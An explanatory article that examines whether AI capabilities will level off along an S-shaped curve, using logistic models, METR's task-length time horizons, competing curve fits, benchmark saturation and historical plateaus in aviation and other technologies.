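# Whether AI capabilities will level off, and where relative to human cognition

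## What a sigmoid is and what levelling off would mean for AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since about 2019. On several measures the improvement has been close to exponential, meaning that the measured quantity doubles at roughly equal intervals. No physical quantity doubles forever. Populations run short of food and epidemics run short of people to infect, so their growth slows and levels off, tracing an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Researchers disagree about when AI capabilities will level off, and about whether they would do so below, near or far above human abilities.

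Both camps accept that limits exist. The news outlet Axios, in *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025), stated the sceptics' premise that doublings can continue indefinitely in the abstract, but every real growth curve eventually hits a limit. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, grants that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids but argues that little follows from this, because it leaves open when growth will slow. It also leaves open the level at which growth will stop. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects AI to flatten once it reaches human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". A reader who replied there also expected a sigmoid, but one that levels off far above human level.

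Researchers also disagree about where AI is on the curve now. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits sigmoids to recent measurements and projects a plateau in the near future. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four metrics it examined.

### The logistic equation

The most common sigmoid is the logistic curve. Write h for capability and t for time. The curve obeys

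dh/dt = r·h·(1 − h/K)

The left side is the speed at which capability grows. K is the ceiling, the value that h approaches but does not exceed. The rate r is the proportional growth rate far below the ceiling, where h/K is close to zero, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost purely exponential. As h rises the bracket shrinks, and it reaches zero at h = K. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, call this factor the damping term; it works as a brake. For a starting value h₀ the solution is

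h(t) = K / (1 + ((K − h₀)/h₀)·e^(−rt))

The inflection point is the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. A logistic curve reaches it at half the ceiling, at time ln((K − h₀)/h₀)/r.

Suppose that capability is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system can complete, and that it starts at 1 hour and doubles every 4 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives that pace for the best-known chart of this kind. Then r is ln 2 divided by 4, or about 0.173 per month, and the inflection comes after about 26.5 months if the ceiling is 100 hours, or about 53 months if it is 10,000 hours.

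| Months | Pure exponential | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 24 | 64 | 39 | 64 |
| 36 | 512 | 84 | 487 |
| 48 | 4,096 | 98 | 2,906 |
| 60 | 32,768 | 99.7 | 7,662 |

When the ceiling K is much larger than the starting value, each doubling of K delays the inflection by one doubling time, here 4 months. A ceiling ten times higher therefore delays it by about 13 months, and one a hundred times higher by about 27 months. Uncertainty of "give or take a magnitude" about the ceiling thus has little effect on the estimated date of the inflection, but it leaves a very wide range for what the finished system could do.

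The table also shows that the early part of a curve is a poor guide to where it will level off. After a year, the two logistic columns differ by about 6%, although their ceilings differ by a factor of 100. At 5% of the ceiling, the bracket equals 0.95, so growth is 5% below the exponential rate. A doubling that took 4 months then takes 4.2, a change that few measurements of AI are precise enough to detect.

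If growth is logistic, the absence of a bend rules out low ceilings. An observer who could detect a 20% fall in the growth rate, and sees none, can conclude that the ceiling, K, is more than five times the present level. But the observer can't tell whether it is six times the present level or a million times.

For other sigmoids, early data contain even less information about the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves in which nothing slows growth until the curve reaches half its ceiling. Two such curves with different ceilings are identical until the lower one reaches its halfway mark, so even perfect data from before that point could not distinguish them. Even with an ordinary sigmoid, early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate and very little about the ceiling, and the reverse is true of data from after the inflection.

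Someone who has only the early part of a growth curve must decide whether and where to draw a bend. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, one reader complains that people who sketch an S-curve tend to put the present at its midpoint when it may be at the 1% mark. (The example with K = 100 starts at that mark, more than two years before its inflection.) The post's author replies that a chart without any bend is certain to be wrong in the long run, and that modellers should at least guess where growth ends. A third participant had bet $250 that AI task lengths would grow more slowly than exponentially, and said that the bet rested on a list of concrete reasons specific to AI rather than on a fitted sigmoid. That approach seems sounder, because the early curve does not determine K, which has to be estimated from knowledge of what limits growth.

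For someone who doesn't know what drives a trend, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* proposes Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the trend will last, at the median, about as long again as it already has. In the rule's usual form, a trend that has run for t years has a t/(t + T) probability of lasting another T years. If the current era of AI began in 2019, seven years before the estimate, the trend has a 7/9 chance of lasting two more years and a 22% chance of breaking within them. The result depends on the start date, which the essay describes as somewhat arbitrary, and it applies only to someone who treats AI as a black box. The rule also gives no estimate of how capable AI will be when the trend ends.

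### What the vertical axis measures

A percentage score on a fixed set of questions must flatten as it nears 100%, even if the underlying ability keeps improving. Other measures have no fixed maximum. The most widely cited of these is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, and paid engineers to make timed attempts at them, typically about four per task. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks with no valid measurement, METR used an expert's estimate.

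AI systems then attempt the same tasks, around eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each system, METR fits a curve of success probability against the logarithm of task length, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human rather than the AI. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

The same progress can look exponential when measured by time horizon and S-shaped when measured by success rate. In METR's statistical model, the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer. If, for simplicity, we assume that doubling a system's horizon doubles its odds on any given task, a system with a 1-hour horizon has odds of 1 to 8 on an 8-hour task, a success rate of 11%. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, the success rate on that task rises to 50% after one year, 89% after two and 98% after three.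 The success rate follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, even though the horizon grows exponentially throughout.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a mathematical study of AI that helps to build better AI, gives a parallel example from chess. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. Because Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period. Neither description is more correct. Ord also points out that an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, however long the task. Such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, which the test does not cover.

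A time horizon in hours is easy to over-interpret. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data and found that, for AI systems, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ little in difficulty. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The choice of tasks also matters. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that enlarging the task suite changed the estimates for 14 re-tested models somewhat, mostly within their earlier margins of error.

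The gap is far wider between benchmark tasks and ordinary office work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-style horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about research work inside their own companies. The benchmark-style horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam reconstructed the benchmark horizons from another index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a large error would still leave a gap.

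That other index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines each model's results from many benchmarks into a single score. The score has no cap at 100%. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, the ECI uses the same family of statistical methods as the time horizon but does not tie the result to any outside quantity such as human working time. Its units are therefore arbitrary. A score of 150 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 75, and a straight line on the index could be an exponential on another, equally natural scale. A change in slope, such as a halving of the yearly gain in points, would still indicate that something has changed.

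Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Effective compute adjusts this figure for better algorithms, so a method that needs half the operations for the same result counts as twice the compute. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it according to its score on each attempt. Inputs such as compute can rise without a matching rise in ability. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current kinds of AI system good at work whose quality no algorithm can score.

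### What exactly could flatten

Levelling off can mean a plateau, where growth has nearly stopped, or a slowdown, where growth continues at a lower rate. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown. It estimates that time horizons have lately grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expects growth to return to a slower pace once RL takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. At threefold a year, horizons would still double every seven and a half months. Ord describes a related case in which each round of AI research needs some minimum time. Accelerating growth then settles into a steady exponential or a straight line, so the speed of improvement hits a limit but the level does not.

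Sometimes scores level off only because the test has too few hard tasks left. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described METR's task suite as nearly saturated. The newest model solved so much of it that the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that plenty of headroom remains for anyone who demands 80% or 95% success. That is fair, and it means that a set of tasks can be exhausted for one purpose and still useful for another. METR responded to the near-saturation by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as rising fast and getting harder to measure.

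A task can also have a best possible result. Perfect play at noughts and crosses gives a draw, and no amount of intelligence can improve on that. Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner could lose a game whose rules favour the other side or fail to predict a chaotic system. A flat curve on such a task shows the limit of the task, and AI may keep improving at other tasks.

Stanford University's AI100 study, which convenes an expert panel every five years, concluded in November 2026 that developers who build AI with ever more data and compute are running short of new high-quality data, and that this method costs too much at the frontier. The panel expects the next phase to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). If the panel is right, one method is levelling off and others will take over, much as turbojets replaced propellers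 in setting airspeed records. RL may also have a limit, since it works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that calls for judgment, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. A single result like this cannot show whether models have reached a ceiling or developers have not yet learned to train the skill.

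AI as a whole would level off only if every available method did so and nobody found a replacement. Ord lists several limits at which that could happen. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, followed by the most intelligence that a given amount of matter and energy can support. Silicon chips or neural networks may reach their limits well below either of these. So may systems whose training data lack information that people never write down, and an AI that improves itself may stall earlier still because of flaws in its starting design. These limits could be many orders of magnitude apart. Progress can also stop at a lower level for economic reasons. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* says the airspeed record stopped rising partly because of a lack of economic and regulatory will to build anything faster.

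### Three standards of human level

Whether any of these ceilings is above or below "human level" depends on the standard, which may be the median person, the best expert in each field, or a large organisation of experts. An AI system can meet a higher standard in one area while failing a lower one in another. Marcus says that a 16-hour horizon on software tasks does not show that the system could watch a new two-hour film and sensibly discuss the plot, which most adults can do.

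The best-expert standard goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Ord quotes, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass the intellectual activities "of any man however clever". METR's time horizon uses working professionals to set the task lengths, rather than the median person or the best expert. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* proposes as a ceiling a very intelligent human who keeps all of human knowledge in mind. That ceiling is above the best expert, because no real person has mastered every field.

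Matching an organisation is a higher standard still, and AI could meet it without any single system becoming cleverer. In the economic models that Ord reviews, AI labour equals computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so a company with enough chips can run many copies of an expert-level system at once. The lower ceiling in the worked example, a task of 100 hours, is two and a half weeks of work for one engineer. The higher ceiling, a task of 10,000 hours, would take that engineer five years. Work rarely divides perfectly, but if it did, a firm with a hundred engineers could finish the longer task in two and a half weeks.

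## Curves fitted to measured AI capability

Most searches for a bend in AI progress use METR's time horizons, because these place models from 2019 to 2026 on one scale. Analysts using nearly the same data have reported a steady exponential, an acceleration, and a bend that has already passed. Much of the disagreement comes from how they fit their curves.

### METR's two regressions

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe METR's method in two steps. They first take each AI model separately and relate its chance of success, p, to the length of the task:

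p = σ((log h − log t)·β), where σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

Here t is the time a skilled human takes to complete the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The regression finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures.

Kwa and colleagues then take the logarithm of each model's horizon and fit a straight line to it against release date, so the fitted horizon grows exponentially. For frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025, they found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

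The function σ is a sigmoid in task length, not time, so its shape does not imply a plateau in progress. It describes one model on one date, and its flat upper end means only that the model nearly always succeeds at very short tasks. METR would use the same function if progress had stopped. This step does not assume exponential growth either. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the growth pattern is a finding about the models.

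Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the line more than any single horizon. Tasks that take humans equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI, and a suite that contains easy ones raises every model's horizon together. The horizon also depends on whose completion times are used. On a small set of METR's own coding jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers on contrived tasks. This is a serious objection to taking "12 hours" literally, but it matters less for detecting a bend in the line, provided that the bias stays about the same from one model to the next.

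Marcus considers unreliability the main weakness of these systems, and he thinks a 50% success rate is too low a bar to show whether they are reliable. Kwa and colleagues also computed horizons on METR's tasks at 80% success. These horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than those at 50%, but they doubled every 204 days, almost the same pace. Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure horizons at 95%. If the fitted curve held that far, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about 3 hours at 80% and half an hour at 95%.

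### Horizons from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time-horizon estimates from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A LessWrong user, tdo (2025), noted the mid-2025 values in *tdko's Shortform* when GPT-5 came out. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's newest results on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. These figures are second-hand, and "about a work week" is less precise than METR's earlier estimates.

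| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | tdo |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | tdo |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
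| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 16 hours or more | Marcus |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | Faisal |

The rows are not all based on the same tasks. METR changed its task suite in January 2026. Lee's later figure for GPT-5 is 3 hours, and Kwa and colleagues report 110 minutes for o3.

Estimates near the top of the range are also very uncertain, because the suite was nearly saturated. Lee concluded in April 2026 that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR told readers that "extremely noisy" was meant literally. METR leaves models with horizons above 16 hours out of its trend line, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents and the software market, follows the same rule. A line fitted this way cannot show whether progress has sped up or slowed down among the newest models.

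Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are similarly difficult. This similarity distorts the middle of the table. Most of the growth from GPT-4 to o1 fell within that range, so the tenfold increase overstates the gain in ability. Each doubling since then has probably required a larger gain. If so, the chart understates how much progress has sped up since 2024.

### A sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025

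In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani challenged METR's exponential fit. By their account, METR considered a sigmoid over time in an appendix, found that its inflection point was far in the future, and therefore ruled out an early plateau. They object that METR gave no numbers for this comparison. METR's main text compares the exponential only with a straight line and a hyperbola, both of which fit worse.

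Ge and colleagues took METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted the curve

h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The best fit has its inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Its mean squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the curve on the same data they used to fit it. They also say that comparing their score with METR's is not fair, because they minimised errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. They call continued exponential growth plausible. They want to show that forecasts of it are fragile, and they do not offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

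The choice between raw and logarithmic errors has a large effect. Suppose a curve predicts twice the measured horizon for both GPT-2 and o3. The raw error is 2 seconds for GPT-2 and about 110 minutes for o3, so after squaring, the o3 error counts roughly 11 million times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors count equally. The exponential's score of 340, multiplied by 15 models, is about 5,100 squared minutes, and a 71-minute error on a single model would account for all of it.

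A rough reconstruction shows that a curve can match the early models poorly and still score well. The reconstructed curve has a ceiling of 200 minutes, an inflection on 6 June 2025, and a steepness that puts o1 at its measured 40 minutes. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 25 seconds, where METR measured 4 minutes, and GPT-2 a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second, where METR measured 2 seconds. Both errors are minor when measured in squared minutes. An analyst may reasonably care most about recent models, but the comparison between 27 and 340 then depends on about six models released within a single year.

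### Later models against the implied ceiling

A logistic curve reaches its inflection at half its ceiling, so the ceiling of Ge and colleagues' curve can be estimated from its inflection point and checked against later models. Around the inflection date, 6 June 2025, the best measured horizons were between 1 hour 32 minutes, for o3, and 1 hour 50 minutes, for xAI's Grok 4 in July. The fitted curve passes within about 5 minutes of a typical data point, so its ceiling should be about twice those values, between 3 and 4 hours.

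Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the fitted data, already had a horizon of about 5 hours. Part of its excess over the sigmoid's ceiling may come from METR's change of tasks, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by about a third. Raising the ceiling by half, which more than allows for that change, gives roughly 4.5 to 5.5 hours. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than twice as high, although the lower end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is still within that range. Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, is far above it. The single sigmoid with a bend in mid-2025 therefore does not fit the later models.

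METR's original exponential also proved too low. In January 2026 Cotra extended the long-run trend and got a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of the year. Her own median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

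### Two sigmoids multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation for why growth might look exponential shortly before it levels off. They divide capability into a base model and a separate skill of reasoning, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

The base component b and the reasoning component r are both sigmoids in the release date, and r counts only for models trained to reason. Because the components multiply, rapid growth in reasoning can keep the total rising after the base has slowed. In the fitted curve, the base component's inflection point is 21 November 2024 and the reasoning component's is 6 June 2026. The curve's mean squared error is 204, lower than that of METR's exponential but much higher than the single sigmoid's, and it has more parameters than either. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that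 multiplying the components is an unvalidated assumption.

This model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, so it could not be properly tested before that summer. Its reasoning component was at half its maximum in June 2026 and can at most double after that. Its base component passed half its maximum in 2024 and has less than one doubling left, probably much less. The product of the two can grow less than fourfold from its mid-2026 level, and probably only about twofold. With a doubling time of 207 days, METR's exponential reaches a time horizon of about 5 hours in early July 2026 if counted from GPT-2, or 8 hours if counted from o3. The model's ceiling is therefore likely to be around 10 to 16 hours and cannot exceed about 32.

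A work week is about 40 hours. If Faisal's account of METR's November results is right, GPT-6 Astra has passed this ceiling as well. That would not necessarily refute Ge and colleagues, who predict a plateau only if no further breakthrough arrives. Marcus points to a possible breakthrough when he attributes much of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification and other conventional software built around AI models. But if every continued rise counts as a new breakthrough, their forecast cannot be used to predict when growth will end. Ge and colleagues accept this, and leave the question of whether to expect another breakthrough to people who know the field.

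They also prove a theorem about a simplified version of the model. It multiplies k sigmoids of equal steepness whose inflections come at regular intervals α. Between the first and last inflections, the product is roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²)

where x is time. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives a proportional growth rate of k − x/α. Before the first inflection the rate is k. It then falls steadily and reaches zero at the last inflection, so doubling times should lengthen throughout. With two components, the doubling time is already twice its original length once the first has levelled off.

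Measured doubling times have shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal reports 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for late 2026. The individual changes are uncertain because these figures come from different task suites and periods, and Kwa and colleagues got 143 days for 2024 models alone. Still, the overall shortening is the opposite of what the theorem implies.

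That result is stronger evidence against the simplified theorem than against the general idea. The theorem assumes that every component exists from the start, but reasoning was added in 2024 and could have raised the growth rate then. The two-part model does predict a slowdown after June 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months is not evidence of one, though METR has published few results since then.

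### Four curves that fit equally well

The case for continued exponential growth has a similar weakness. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) re-analysed METR's results with a method from educational testing that estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Moss then modelled ability over time with four different curves. A straight line gives exponential growth in the horizon, a quadratic gives accelerating growth, a power law allows growth either faster or slower than exponential, and an S-curve puts a ceiling on ability.

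All four fit about equally well. Moss scored them by how well each predicts results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about 6 points. But their mean forecast dates for reaching two very long horizons are far apart.

| Path of ability | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
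| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted levels off in hours, while Moss's levels off in ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of hours. A horizon can therefore double many more times before a ceiling of Moss's kind becomes visible. Such a ceiling is also harder to rule out, and results from later models have not clearly done so.

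The power law could have bent either way, but Moss found no support for growth slower than exponential. A METR researcher replied that the pre-2024 models left out of the main analysis would fit the straight line or a slightly faster curve best. When Moss added those models, the four scores moved even closer together, although a kink appeared around 2024 that no smooth curve matched well. If Astra's work week and the 3.6-month doubling time both hold, AI would reach even a calendar month, about 730 hours, around the end of 2027. That is close to the dates from the two faster curves and well before the date from the straight line, but it is also an extrapolation.

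Moss also claimed that METR overstates horizons at 80% success by about a factor of ten, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss got about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task. METR researchers answered that their curve already accounts for most of this variation. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty, since only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. The 80% horizon therefore remains uncertain by more than a factor of ten, but Moss found that this uncertainty moves the forecast dates by only about a year.

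### The Capabilities Index and tests that fill up

The ECI is a partial check on METR's chart because it draws on many benchmarks. Its nearly linear rise is compatible with exponential growth in horizons because ability in METR's model corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon. Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). Marcus noted that Mythos Preview, whose position on METR's chart had alarmed people, was close to the ECI trend.

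According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR examined Anthropic for eleven weeks and reported in November 2026 that scores on the company's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The series includes unreleased models. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

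Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, that it may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot verify the acceleration. Even without the acceleration, the index shows no slowdown.

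Percentage scores are much less useful for finding a plateau. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models soon learn to ace each new benchmark. Researchers then replace it with a harder one whose scores are not comparable, so the results can't be joined into one long trend. A model can also score high and have little practical ability. By 2018 language models had beaten humans on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most work.

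A test can become too easy to measure models precisely even while progress is speeding up. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks that a model must answer without writing out its reasoning. The researchers' median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons on these tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026 they estimated that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it had solved so much of the test suite that they could only place the true value between 8 minutes and an hour.

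### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

All these curves describe tasks selected for testing, mostly in software. To test whether the trend holds on less tidy work, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate, and no plateau appeared. All the tasks had automatic scoring, so the check does not cover work that only a person can judge. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 update, models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

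Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and work inside AI companies is widening. He estimates from the ECI that the best model on 1 September 2026 would have a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. His central estimate of the horizon for OpenAI's research work is about 12 minutes, and his estimate for Google's is about 9 minutes, so the benchmark horizon is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. These ratios are larger than those he found when he compared the same models on benchmarks and internal work. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

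OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check on METR's trend. The iXBT report gives the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete on their own. That share rose from 23% in March to 46% in the autumn for tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of 4 to 8 hours. A logistic curve through the two March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and one through the two autumn figures gives about 2 hours 15 minutes. At that rate the horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks.

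At 80% success, the same two curves give horizons of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in the autumn. These figures are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in the data, but they are close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. Both descriptions of OpenAI's progress can therefore be right, because its agents have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks and only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones. On METR's benchmark, by contrast, the horizons at 50% and 80% success have doubled at nearly the same pace.

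At 50% success, the time horizon on benchmarks is a work week, about 18 times the horizon inside OpenAI. If the internal horizon doubled every five months, it would reach a work week in under two years, so the gap would amount to a delay. A horizon at 80% success that hardly moves would look more like a plateau in reliability. However, OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed the tasks they hand over as the models improved, and harder tasks would hide some of the progress. Results also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code to run and serve models. Two readings from one company are too few to tell a plateau from a shift toward harder work.

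## How earlier technologies levelled off and how forecasts of it fared

The record for AI covers only a few years, and nobody knows whether or where its capabilities will level off. Some older technologies have already levelled off, and their histories show what happened when one method stopped producing gains and whether forecasters predicted it.

### The airspeed record

Aircraft offer one of the clearest cases of real levelling. The table gives a selection of the official speed records.

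| Date | Aircraft | Propulsion | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | propeller | 41 |
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | propeller | 755 |
| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | jet | 976 |
| March 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | jet | 1,822 |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | jet | 3,332 |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird | jet | 3,530 |

Between 1906 and 1939 the air speed record doubled about every eight years. Piston-engined propeller aircraft improved little after that, and by 2017 the fastest had reached 855 km/h in level flight, only 13% more than in 1939. Jets raised the record 3.6-fold between 1945 and 1976, doubling it about every 17 years, and nobody has broken it since. A forecaster who extended the jet-age trend from 1976 would have predicted about 29,000 km/h for 2026, roughly the speed of a spacecraft in low orbit.

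*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* says that the last engine type, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. In *Eldon Joersz* (2016), an interview published by the FAI, the international body that certifies aviation records, the pilot who set the record describes a narrower limit that applied to one aircraft, the Blackbird, which entered service in 1966. Its crew had to keep the engine's compressor at or below 427 °C, and they reached that temperature at 3.29 times the speed of sound. The X-15, a rocket plane, flew at 7,274 km/h in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 10,870 km/h in 2004 with an air-breathing engine.

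Faster flight was therefore possible, but nobody paid for a crewed jet that could break the record. Joersz recalls that some people always thought the Blackbird was too expensive to keep flying. The US Air Force ordered few of them (Lockheed built 32) and stopped flying them in 1998. One pilot's memory is weak evidence about why no government bought a successor, but it fits the essay's view that money and political will ran out before aircraft reached a physical limit.

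### Stacked S-curves

When a new method replaces an exhausted one, overall performance can keep rising even though each method follows its own S-curve. Innovation researchers call this pattern stacked S-curves. Devendra Sahal, who studied the history of machines such as tractors and locomotives, described it using "technological guideposts", which are basic designs that engineers refine for years. Progress stops when they have found the best version of a design, and resumes when someone introduces a new design.

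Sahal's data are part of AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), a collection of 11 long performance records from a group that researches the future of AI. The records contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21. The most dramatic record is for the brightest artificial light. Brightness stayed flat for 17 years from 1943, rose ten-billion-fold in the 16 years after the laser arrived, and then stayed flat for another 19. A sigmoid fitted in the 1950s might have described the older lamps very well, but its ceiling would have been ten billion times too low.

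Stacking can also end, or at least pause for decades. The land speed record went through plateaus of 12, 24 and 27 years. Jet-powered cars ended the second in 1963, and another jet car, ThrustSSC, ended the third in September 1997 and raised its own record to 1,228 km/h in October. That record still stands, so the present plateau is already the longest of the four. The airspeed record has stood for 50 years. But even half a century without progress does not prove that a stack is finished. The records for the tallest structure and the longest bridge span rose again after standing still for 46 and 45 years.

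AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, without a statistical test, and collected the records to illustrate that progress can stop, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) made a more systematic comparison in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, following 25 technologies in six markets over several decades. They tested whether performance follows a smooth curve, using models that included an exponential and three S-shaped curves (logistic, Bass and Gompertz). They compared these with their own model, Step And Wait, in which performance stays flat, jumps, and stays flat again, with steps and waits of irregular length.

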